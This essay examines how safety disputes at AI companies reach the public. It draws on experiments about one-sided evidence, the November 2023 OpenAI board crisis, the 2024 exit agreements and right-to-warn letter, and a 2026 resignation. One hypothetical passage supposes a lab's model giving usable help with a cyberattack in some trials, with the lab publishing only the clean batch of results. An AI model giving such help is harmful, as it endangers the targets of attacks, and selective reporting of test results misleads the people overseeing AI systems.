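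A claim that nobody can verify may carry no information, even when a party is free to make it. Without logs, Larkfield would want to announce "no failures" whatever had happened. Much of what matters in a safety dispute can't be verified. The head of testing remembers warning the executives in a meeting, and they remember a calm discussion of trade-offs. If Larkfield says it dismissed her for poor work but can't show the reviews, readers can't check the claim.

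The competition that Milgrom and Roberts described fails if speaking is too risky for one side. The head of testing could lose so much if Larkfield catches her leaking that she might keep even alarming logs to herself. Larkfield could then publish its successes without fear of contradiction. But she can discuss her own employment record more freely than the company can.

These failures leave readers ignorant but don't necessarily favour either side. In the example with an even chance of trials, sceptical readers misjudge individual companies but are right on average because their mistakes cancel out, though real readers may be less sceptical.

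### What people do with one-sided evidence

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave 137 Californian students short summaries of six legal disputes. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore for false arrest after the manager had the police handcuff him for trespassing. All the students had the same background facts. Some also read both sides' arguments, while others read only one side's or none. The arguments added no new facts. The students then predicted how many of 20 people who had read both sides had voted for the plaintiff.

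The instructions repeatedly told students that the 20 voters had seen more than the students had. Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments still predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, compared with 9.5 among those who read only the defendant's arguments and 11.3 among those who read both.

One-sided evidence also made people more confident, apparently because a consistent story feels more certain than a disputed one. The students each gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. The ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide for students who had read one side and 11.1 for those who had read both, although reading one side never made the predictions more accurate.

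The gap was larger when actors playing lawyers delivered longer arguments on video. Students who watched only the plaintiff's lawyer predicted 12.6 votes, compared with 7.7 for those who watched only the defendant's lawyer. In the written cases, one-sided evidence swayed people most when the two sides were evenly matched.

Asking one question first removed more than half of this bias. In a further experiment at Stanford, some students rated whether the missing side's arguments were likely to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read before they made their predictions. The gap between the two groups' predictions was 2.7 votes for these students, compared with 7.1 for those who weren't asked. On average, the students who were asked expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker, so the bias seems to arise mainly because people don't think about the other side unless prompted.

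Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested the same weakness using numbers instead of lawyers. Participants at the University of Bonn estimated the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, and showed numbers from the other side only when it needed them to reach a minimum of three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it.

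In one round the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90, which average 110. A participant who guessed "above 100" saw only the first four, which average 130. She could work out that the two missing numbers were below 100, and so 70 on average. Averaging the four visible numbers with two 70s gives 110. A control group saw a 70 in place of each missing number, and its average estimate was 109.8. Participants who had to account for the missing numbers themselves gave an average estimate of 119.4.

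Over all the rounds, the average estimate fell about halfway between the right answer and the answer people would get by ignoring the missing numbers, but few individuals were halfway. Among those who used a consistent method, 87% either corrected fully or didn't correct at all. The public's reaction to a one-sided story may be similarly divided, with some readers allowing fully for what they haven't been told and others not allowing for it at all.

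Enke found that most people could do the arithmetic. Nearly 80% gave the right answer when he asked them directly for the average of a set of numbers that were all above or all below 100. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers they couldn't see cut the average error from 50% to 30% of what it would have been if people had ignored those numbers entirely, but feedback on six practice rounds didn't help. People also made smaller errors when the visible numbers were easier to add up, which suggests that busy readers are less likely to wonder what is missing.

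Unlike those two experiments, the laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) had a sender who could choose what to hide. The game was very like the Larkfield example. The sender saw a secret whole number from one to five and could report it truthfully or stay silent, and the receiver then guessed the number. The sender earned more for a higher guess and the receiver for a more accurate one, so a receiver who followed the unravelling argument would take silence to mean a one.

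Senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would respond, and they withheld more when they expected less scepticism. Repeated feedback reduced the receivers' error. Feedback may have worked here and not in Bonn because people played many more rounds here.

People also seem to be this credulous when they spend their own money. *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), by Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, examines 1,303 widely released films. Studios sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens, usually because it is bad. Withheld films earned 10% to 30% more at the American box office than reviewed films of similar quality, so some cinemagoers evidently didn't take the missing reviews as a warning. However, the studios chose which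 films to withhold, and adjusting statistically for quality can't rule out every other difference between the two groups.

More recent work has found the same error when people learn from the experience of others. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of selection neglect in an experimental investment game. People judged from the evidence they saw without allowing for how it was selected. The error was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. Skilled investors turn down bad projects, so the results others see are better than those the average project would produce.

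None of these experiments involved an AI lab, and most participants had no reason to distrust the side they heard from. But allowing for missing information was in some ways easier in the experiments than it is in real life. Brenner's students knew that an opposing argument existed, and the Bonn participants knew exactly how the computer chose what to show them. Someone reading about Larkfield doesn't know how many trials it ran or who decided which to publish, and is unlikely to get the feedback that helped in the disclosure game, since the files may stay closed for years. The same error would mislead a reader who has seen only the head of testing's resignation thread.

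### How true results can mislead

Laboratory experiments show how individuals treat a few pieces of evidence. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) examines what happens when selected evidence keeps arriving, using a computer model of the tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking.

In the model, scientists compare two options. The old one succeeds half the time. The new one succeeds slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Those who favour it test it in every round. Everyone in the network updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

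Policymakers do no research. They start out doubtful about the new option and hear results directly from some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who sees every result and passes on only those that make the new option look worse. These results are all real, and policymakers treat them like any others.

Chance alone produces plenty of results that the propagandist can use. If 20 scientists each test the new option ten times, about five of them will see it succeed less than half the time, although it is the better option. With 1,000 trials each, almost none would.

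In many runs the scientists correctly settled on the new option while the policymakers became nearly certain that the old one was better. Weatherall and colleagues describe this as a tug of war, in which a policymaker's belief changes from one round to the next roughly as follows:

$$B_{t+1} = Y_P \times Y_S \times B_t$$

Here *B* is the probability the policymaker gives to the new option being better. The scientists' evidence multiplies it by *Y_S*, which is greater than one on average, and the propagandist's selection multiplies it by *Y_P*, which is less than one. If their product is below one, each round of debate moves the policymaker further from the truth. Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists, when the new option was clearly superior and when each experiment was large.

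The propagandist can also be a researcher who runs honest experiments but publishes only the convenient ones. An AI lab is closer to this position, since it runs many of the tests of its own models. Suppose Larkfield's model gives usable help with a cyberattack in 4% of trials. If the company runs five batches of 50 trials, there is an even chance that in at least one batch the model never gives such help. Larkfield could publish only that batch, with complete and accurate logs. Weatherall and colleagues found that this tactic works much better with many small studies than with a few large ones.

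Even a well-meaning journalist can slow the public's progress towards the truth by giving each option equal space, which can make the evidence look more evenly balanced than it is. In another version, policymakers heard only from a journalist who reported one result for each option in every round. They still moved towards the truth, but in many cases much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything or picked two results at random.

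The model assumes that policymakers never consider why so many of the propagandist's results point the same way. In the main version, they can also count a result twice if it reaches them by two routes. When the researchers prevented double counting, the propagandist had less influence, especially over policymakers who listened to many scientists. The model can therefore show that true but selected results are enough to mislead people who don't correct for selection, but it can't show how many real people fail to do so.

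The model is also a poor guide to a dispute over conduct. Many scientists can repeatedly test whether a drug works, but whether Larkfield's executives ignored a warning in June is a question about one event, and no independent community keeps producing new evidence about it. A company that controls all the files could therefore mislead the public for longer than the model's propagandist, who can't stop the scientists from speaking. But a single leaked email could settle the matter in a day, which no single experiment in the model could do.

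### Don't people already distrust AI companies?

A critic could reply that readers who already doubt what companies tell them don't need to follow this reasoning. Such doubt is common. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, as did 55% of the AI experts whom Pew surveyed separately. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for tighter regulation, 82% of American voters said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI.

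Researchers start with more goodwill. Pew found in October 2024 that 76% of American adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. That should help a safety dissenter with a scientific background, although the question was about scientists in general, not those at AI companies. Dissenters usually depend on journalists, whom the public trusts much less. In September 2025 Gallup found that 28% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly, the lowest figure it had recorded.

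These polls differ in their questions and dates, and all of them predate 2026. Still, their results make it unlikely that the public simply believes whatever a lab announces. But people can distrust a company in general without correcting for something it has left out.

A reader who distrusts Larkfield might always add one failure to the number she would otherwise believe. If Larkfield publishes complete logs showing one failure, she overestimates by concluding that there were two. In another year it conceals four failures, and she adds one to the usual average of two, so her estimate of three is too low. A better correction would depend on what Larkfield could have published and whether it was free to do so. General distrust also doesn't help her when a news article omits a memo because the reporter never learned that it existed.

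Doctors have shown the same kind of blanket distrust. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American physicians summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and source of funding. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when industry had funded the trial as when the government's National Institutes of Health had. The reduction was about the same for rigorous trials as for weak ones. Suspicion of industry research is reasonable, but doctors should have been less suspicious of the rigorous trials.

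Readers who expect a lab to hide things, and who ignore the quality of the evidence, can end up favouring a dissenter who is wrong. They may fill every gap with the dissenter's explanation without asking what the dissenter has left out. Such distrust also weakens the company's reason to be open. Unravelling starts because a company with good results gains by proving them. If readers would dismiss Larkfield's logs as public relations, Larkfield would have little reason to publish them, even if they showed no failures.

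## Did communications decide the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023?

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave almost no reason. Within five days it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Those directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, which no resigning researcher has, but a common explanation is that they lost because they failed to explain themselves.

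### From the dismissal to the return

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business and had a duty to make AGI benefit humanity rather than to enrich investors. The board's six members were Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president), Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist), and three outsiders with no shares in the company. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman.

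In OpenAI's (2023) announcement, the directors said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no example. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and predicted a "seamless transition". When the Associated Press (2023) asked what Altman had been less than candid about, a company spokesperson didn't immediately reply.

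Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chairman, resigned the same day. Three more people left, including the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft, which had pledged $13 billion to OpenAI, did not publicly side with Altman at first. O'Brien (2023) quotes its statement that it "remains committed to Mira and their team".

On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, sent staff a memo that soon reached reporters. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written that Monday, quotes him as saying that the decision "was not made in response to malfeasance" or to anything in the company's financial, safety or security practices. He attributed it to "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". This left open who was at fault, while the directors' phrase, "not consistently candid", had blamed Altman.

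Altman posted on X that he loved the OpenAI team, and employees reposted the message with heart emojis. On Sunday he posted a photograph of himself at the office wearing a visitor's badge. A Platformer journalist who had interviewed Altman two days before the dismissal wrote that the posts made him look like "a deposed elected official about to be swept back into power". The directors ran no such campaign, and Toner declined to comment when the journalist emailed her.

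Altman and the directors were privately negotiating what to say in public, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg News' *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023). Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views while he was trying to get one of them removed. The directors feared that an apology for one incident would make that incident look like the only reason for dismissing him. Altman also wanted a statement clearing him of wrongdoing, which they refused to give.

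By Sunday night the directors had replaced Murati, who, according to Fortune (2023), had moved to rehire Altman. Her successor, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, wrote on X that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He didn't say what the reason was. Late that night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join the company to lead a new research team.

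On Monday morning Sutskever apologised for his part in the dismissal and said he wanted Altman back. By mid-afternoon more than 95% of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman and Brockman returned and the directors resigned. The signatories also complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations.

The two sides agreed terms late on Tuesday. Altman would return as chief executive, but not yet as a director. D'Angelo would stay on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman and Taylor confirmed the arrangement in messages to staff on 29 November, and Taylor promised an independent review.

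Reporters meanwhile relied on unnamed sources to fill the gap. Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) recounts two of their explanations. Reuters suggested that a research advance called Q* might have played a part, but other sources soon cast doubt on this. Other outlets reported a clash between Toner, who wanted OpenAI to move slowly, and Altman, who wanted to speed up.

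Many reports called the dismissal a coup. SiliconANGLE used the word in its first-day headline, and the headline of *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) included "boardroom coup" a day later. McCauley later testified that the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). These calls may not explain the headlines, because "coup" is a stock word for a sudden dismissal, and Columbia Journalism Review also used it for Altman's reported attempt to remove Toner. It is still a loaded word for a decision the directors had the authority to make.

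### What came out later

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the previous board's statement had accurately given its reasons and that the board had acted within its powers, but hurriedly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

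The summary doesn't say whether Altman had lied. Readers who saw only the headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) could easily have missed this. Taylor had also told reporters that the review found the old board "acted in good faith" (OODA Loop, 2024).

In her first long interview about the crisis, in May 2024, Toner accused Altman of "withholding information, misrepresenting things" and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). In 2025 Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, published an excerpt from her book about Altman, which drew on dozens of interviews with insiders. The blogger thezvi summarises the excerpt in detail in *OpenAI #12*, though he had argued since 2023 that Altman deserved dismissal.

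Sworn evidence about Altman's dismissal came from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk, a co-founder who now owns a competitor, accused them of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose to enrich themselves. His lawyers used the dismissal to attack Altman's honesty, so the people involved had to answer questions about it. The table compares what the public heard during the crisis with what came out later.

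| Claim | 17 to 22 November 2023 | 2024 and 2025 | Sworn evidence, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman misled the directors | They called him "not consistently candid" but gave no example | Toner gave examples; WilmerHale found a loss of trust | Sutskever described a "consistent pattern of lying"; Altman denied trying to deceive the board |
| He launched ChatGPT without telling them | Not mentioned | Toner said they learned of it on Twitter; Altman said they had discussed release plans | Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" |
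| He misdescribed safety reviews | Lightcap denied that safety practices were a reason | Toner said he gave the board inaccurate information; Hagey reported specific cases | Murati said he falsely told her that lawyers had cleared a model to skip a review |
| The directors acted over AI safety | Sutskever linked the decision to the mission; Lightcap and Shear denied a safety motive | WilmerHale found no concern about product safety or the pace of development | Toner and McCauley stressed honesty and resistance to oversight |

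The ChatGPT complaint is probably true, but its seriousness is hard to judge. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical forum post from 2024, points out that the model behind ChatGPT had been available to developers since March 2022. Employees who bet on how many people would try the chatbot in its first week guessed 100,000 at most. The failure to tell the board looks worse now because ChatGPT became so popular. It would be clear misconduct if the directors had told Altman to notify them of such launches, but no such instruction has become public. Zilis's testimony suggests that the directors minded at the time, but she works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children, so her word alone wouldn't settle much.

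Altman's attempt to remove Toner is more serious. In October 2023, she co-wrote a paper that included some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Bloomberg News reported in December that Altman had told other directors McCauley thought "Helen's obviously got to go", which McCauley disputed. An OpenAI spokesperson said this account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. Hagey later reported that Altman had made the claim to Sutskever. According to an unsigned copy of a trial report, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley also discussed the episode in her testimony.

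The most specific allegations concern safety reviews. Hagey reported that Altman told the directors a joint safety board had approved three improvements to GPT-4, and that Toner found it had approved only one. Separately, Altman told Murati that the legal department had said a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need to go to that board. The company's top lawyer denied saying so. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when Musk's lawyers asked Murati at the trial whether Altman had been telling the truth about the legal advice, she answered "no". An internal email from the company's lawyers would be even better evidence of what they had told him.

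According to the 2024 forum post, public evidence "if anything" favoured Altman on the charge that he lied to get Toner removed, partly because Toner was the only named accuser. The general charge of dishonesty now has much stronger support, since Sutskever, Murati and McCauley have all questioned Altman's honesty under oath. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes a 52-page document that Sutskever wrote at the directors' request. Sutskever testified that Altman had undermined executives and set them against one another, and Murati gave similar evidence.

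Sutskever and Murati weren't fully independent witnesses. Hagey reported that much of Sutskever's evidence consisted of screenshots from Murati, so their accounts partly rest on the same messages. Both also now run their own AI companies. But Sutskever testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, which gave him a strong reason not to damage the company. Murati said she had wanted Altman to stay, so a wish to justify his removal can't explain her evidence.

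Altman rejected the charge, saying "I was not trying to deceive the board" and blaming "misunderstandings" (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Under cross-examination he also conceded "a breakdown of trust between me and the board" (KTVU, *Live updates*). Lightcap and WilmerHale had used almost the same phrase, which would fit whether Altman had lied or the directors had wrongly concluded that he had.

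On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the verdict rested on timing, it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The jury was not asked whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. ABC7 Bay Area's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that the judge had also said this was "not a trial on the safety risks" of AI.

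### Did the directors dismiss Altman over AI safety?

Many people concluded at the time that the directors had acted to slow down dangerous research. The analyst Benedict Evans wrote that the whole drama "came from trying to slow down AI". He had some grounds for this view. Toner and McCauley had worked in the effective altruism movement, which had funded early research on AI risk, and Sutskever led a team working on how to control future "superintelligent" systems. At a staff meeting, Sutskever said Altman's removal was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity".

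Lightcap's denial is weak evidence against this explanation, because he was not a director and the senior executives wanted Altman back. Shear's denial is stronger evidence. The directors had just appointed him and he was worried about AI risk, so he would have had good reason to defend their decision if they had made it for safety reasons. WilmerHale's finding is consistent with Shear's denial, although the new board had an interest in reassuring customers that the products were safe.

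The best evidence that the crisis was not a dispute over safety comes from the directors. Toner said in her interview that the press had overplayed her paper, and that the problem was what Altman did after it appeared. At the trial, she gave no single cause for the dismissal, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that former directors cited a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight".

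But honesty and safety overlapped, because some of the alleged lies concerned safety reviews. Directors can't oversee a review if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them about it. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe Altman, which worried her because she thought the stakes for AI safety were about to rise, according to The Mendocino Voice. Sutskever testified that Altman's behavior didn't help with any "grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely as one, Reuters reports.

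The evidence therefore suggests that the directors dismissed Altman because they didn't trust him, and that trust mattered to them partly because they were responsible for safety. There is little evidence that they were trying to stop a particular model or slow the company down. They were safety dissenters only in the sense that they objected to how Altman dealt with the people overseeing safety.

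thezvi argues that Altman's allies spread the safety story to discredit the directors as zealots. Some may have done so, but Lightcap, who wanted Altman back, told all the staff that safety was not the reason. Reporters also had Sutskever's remark and an existing argument between advocates of faster and slower AI development into which the dismissal seemed to fit. The denials may have hurt the directors more than the safety story did. Platformer observed that together they "all but" exonerated Altman, since they ruled out the obvious reasons for dismissing him and put nothing specific in their place.

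### What brought Altman back?

After Sutskever changed sides, the three outside directors still had a majority on the now four-member board. Sutskever testified that the remaining directors had met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. But the directors gave way when almost the entire staff threatened to leave. Murati testified that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

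Sutskever's reversal can't have been decisive through his vote alone, but it must have damaged the directors' case, because the main author of the complaint was now asking for Altman back. It came after Microsoft's offer and while the staff letter was circulating, so it was partly a result of the pressure. He testified that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend, so Altman's posts on X are unlikely to have changed his mind.

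Microsoft's offer gave employees somewhere to go together, which made their threat to leave more believable. A Microsoft executive also said publicly that the company would match their pay. But talks about Altman's return had been going on since Saturday, and the offer came late on Sunday, so it strengthened a campaign that had already begun. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement, while Musk's lawyer called him "instrumental" in it. Both could be right, because the offer put pressure on the directors whether or not Nadella demanded anything.

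Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing to let them sell shares to investors at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. At that valuation, a 0.01% stake was worth $8.6 million. An employee could have signed the letter to protect this money or out of loyalty to Altman, so a signature alone isn't evidence of either motive. Some may have signed out of fear. People familiar with the directors' thinking told Bloomberg News that employees had been wary of criticising Altman in case he found out. Once most of the staff had signed, anyone who hadn't would also have stood out.

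A researcher could partly separate these motives by comparing how quickly employees with large and small shareholdings signed. New recruits with no shares to sell would be especially useful to include. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Axios' *OpenAI's saga highlights dangers of communication failures* (2023) makes the case for blaming poor communication, contrasting the board's silence with Altman's "consistent outreach". The leadership and strategy consultants it quotes have a professional reason to see the crisis as a failure of planning, but the staff letter supports them. Its signatories complained of having no written evidence, even though the directors had Sutskever's 52 pages.

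Publishing those pages might not have saved the directors, judging by the actions of the two people who knew most about the evidence. Sutskever wrote the document but still voted to bring Altman back. Murati, who had supplied much of the material, wanted him to remain chief executive because she feared the company would collapse. Platformer concluded that the board "was never going to win a fight with him", however well it communicated.

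Sutskever and Murati, however, made their choices when their colleagues were already in revolt. If the board had released its evidence on Friday, some employees might not have joined. Murati herself pressed the directors for a fuller justification, which suggests that even she thought an explanation would matter. Lack of information can't be the whole explanation for Altman's return, and Sutskever's vote wasn't enough to secure it. But we can't tell from the available evidence how many other employees an explanation would have persuaded, or how much loyalty, money, fear and poor communication each contributed to their decisions to sign the letter.

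Whatever part communication played, its most important audience was inside the company. Toner said in her interview that employees were given two options, Altman's immediate return or the destruction of OpenAI, although she thought there were others. McCauley's account of the phone calls, if accurate, describes the same effort to win over the staff directly. Altman was also in contact with Murati, the interim chief executive. In a text exchange shown at the trial, he asked her whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." Press coverage could have encouraged employees to sign the letter, but they could learn what their managers wanted without it.

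### Could the directors have said more?

The directors had some means of making their case. They could publish on OpenAI's website, as they did on the first day, and any of them could have posted on X. Reporters were so eager for an explanation that they printed rumours about Q*. The directors also had lawyers, who Toner said were almost the only people they told in advance.

The directors had much less practical help than their formal power suggests. The four of them had no press office of their own. Three were part-time overseers, and Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI full-time, did not run its communications. The people who could have spread the directors' message reported to executives who wanted Altman back. According to an OpenAI spokesperson, the senior leadership team had unanimously asked for his return and for the directors to resign. The directors could give these executives orders,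 but getting them to campaign against Altman would have been much harder.

Some of the silence was a choice, however. Toner said the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. That explains why they hadn't prepared the staff or Microsoft beforehand, but not why they still gave no examples on Saturday, when he already knew.

Hagey's reporting explains that better. Much of the evidence came from Murati, and the directors were counting on her support as interim chief executive, so they didn't want to expose her as a source. According to thezvi's summary, though, they didn't even tell Murati why they had dismissed Altman. Protecting her identity can't explain that omission, which may have lost them their most important ally.

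Legal caution may also have kept the directors quiet. A detailed public accusation of lying could have led to a defamation suit, and releasing evidence too early might have weakened their position in the talks. The independent review, which they cited in December as their reason for saying nothing more, can't explain their silence during the crisis because it didn't yet exist. Their lawyers' advice from that weekend isn't public, so it is unclear how much the law constrained them.

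A few experienced press officers would have helped with some of this. They could have prepared answers to the questions employees and investors were bound to ask, so that the first detailed account didn't come from Lightcap. They could also have warned that "not consistently candid" would lead people to ask for examples. But they could not have published Murati's screenshots without exposing her, or made the directors release a document they had decided to keep private.

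## Why did some dissenters' accounts from 2024 to 2026 carry further than others?

OpenAI's directors had 52 pages of evidence against Sam Altman in November 2023 and published none of it. In May 2024 a reporter published extracts from other OpenAI documents, and the company backed down within a week. Dissenters who came forward later had less evidence to show, and some of their accounts carried much further than others.

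How far an account carried depends on whether one measures its audience or what changed afterwards. Jacob Coxon's resignation thread of September 2026 reached more people than any earlier resignation from a lab. But of the four cases compared here, only the one from May 2024 ended with a company publicly giving up the practice dissenters had complained about.

### The exit agreements of May 2024

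On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he left that April. He wrote online that the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth, and the New York Times later put their value at about $1.7 million.

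Altman replied on X the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the clause and that it embarrassed him.

On 22 May Piper published a second article, *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees*. She had obtained a termination letter, signed by two senior executives, that required former employees to sign a release to keep their shares. In emails, company representatives had given people seven days to sign and warned that refusing could affect their equity. Altman had signed the founding papers of the company that held employees' shares, and those papers gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel the shares. His signature made his denial harder to believe but didn't disprove it, since chief executives sign long documents they haven't read closely.

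The next day OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

A contract is unusually good evidence in a dispute like this. OpenAI had written it, so it couldn't blame the wording on a resentful ex-employee, and readers could see what was wrong with it without knowing anything about AI. The timing also helped. Ilya Sutskever had announced his departure three days before Piper's first article, and Jan Leike explained his own on the day it appeared, so reporters were already asking why safety staff were leaving.

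OpenAI's employees were the readers with most at stake, because any of them with shares might one day receive the same letter. Six months earlier, the staff had shown what they could do when they acted together. But the company may also have retreated because its lawyers doubted the terms were enforceable. The documents proved that OpenAI had made silence a condition of keeping shares, but not that anyone was keeping quiet about a danger.

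### The "right to warn" letter of June 2024

Two weeks later, on 4 June, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six of the 13, including four who still worked at OpenAI, withheld their names. The eminent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

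The signatories asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to tolerate open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish staff who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

Critics complained that the letter contained few specifics. It listed dangers from entrenched inequality to human extinction, but it described no model, meeting or decision. The signatories explained in the letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising their concerns with anyone except the companies. They added that whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, while much of what worried them was legal.

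OpenAI's concession in May hadn't solved this problem, because it freed former employees from promises not to criticise the company but not from promises of confidentiality. A former employee could now call the company reckless but still couldn't describe the memo that had convinced her of it. The signatories' reason was therefore fair, but anyone with a weak case could give the same reason, so readers couldn't use it to judge how strong the hidden evidence was.

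Joshua Achiam, a researcher still at OpenAI, thought the letter asked for too much disclosure. He argued that its proposals would let safety staff release confidential information whenever they judged it right, and that some of what the labs know is dangerous to publish. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed debate was important, and that it already ran an anonymous hotline for staff.

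Outside the letter, Kokotajlo told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the approval of the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first disputed this and later confirmed it. A checkable fact like this is better evidence than the letter's whole list of dangers, but it concerned a single test two years earlier and revealed more about Microsoft's conduct than about OpenAI's.

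### Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts, which mostly reported what other people believed. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press "express fear privately". In his account, many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He did not accuse either company of faking its safety work, as Stanciuc points out, and the posts contained no document, secret incident or accusation of lawbreaking.

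Colleagues can confirm a claim about what they believe without leaking anything. Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic, backed Coxon within hours. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent systems safe. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported the account, and that Benton called it "broadly accurate".

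These replies supported part of what Coxon had written. Hubinger added that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's accusation that it was gambling with people's lives. Hubinger's 10% figure was a personal estimate. Researchers who thought Coxon was exaggerating had less reason to reply, so the replies showed that some senior staff shared his fear but not how many.

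#### Executives who agreed

Anthropic first responded conventionally, telling CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, while OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo. Then Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the plan.

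Amodei had taken a similar position before Coxon resigned. He signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement in which 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed it. The signatories included 394 people from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) put the total number of signatories at more than 1,200.

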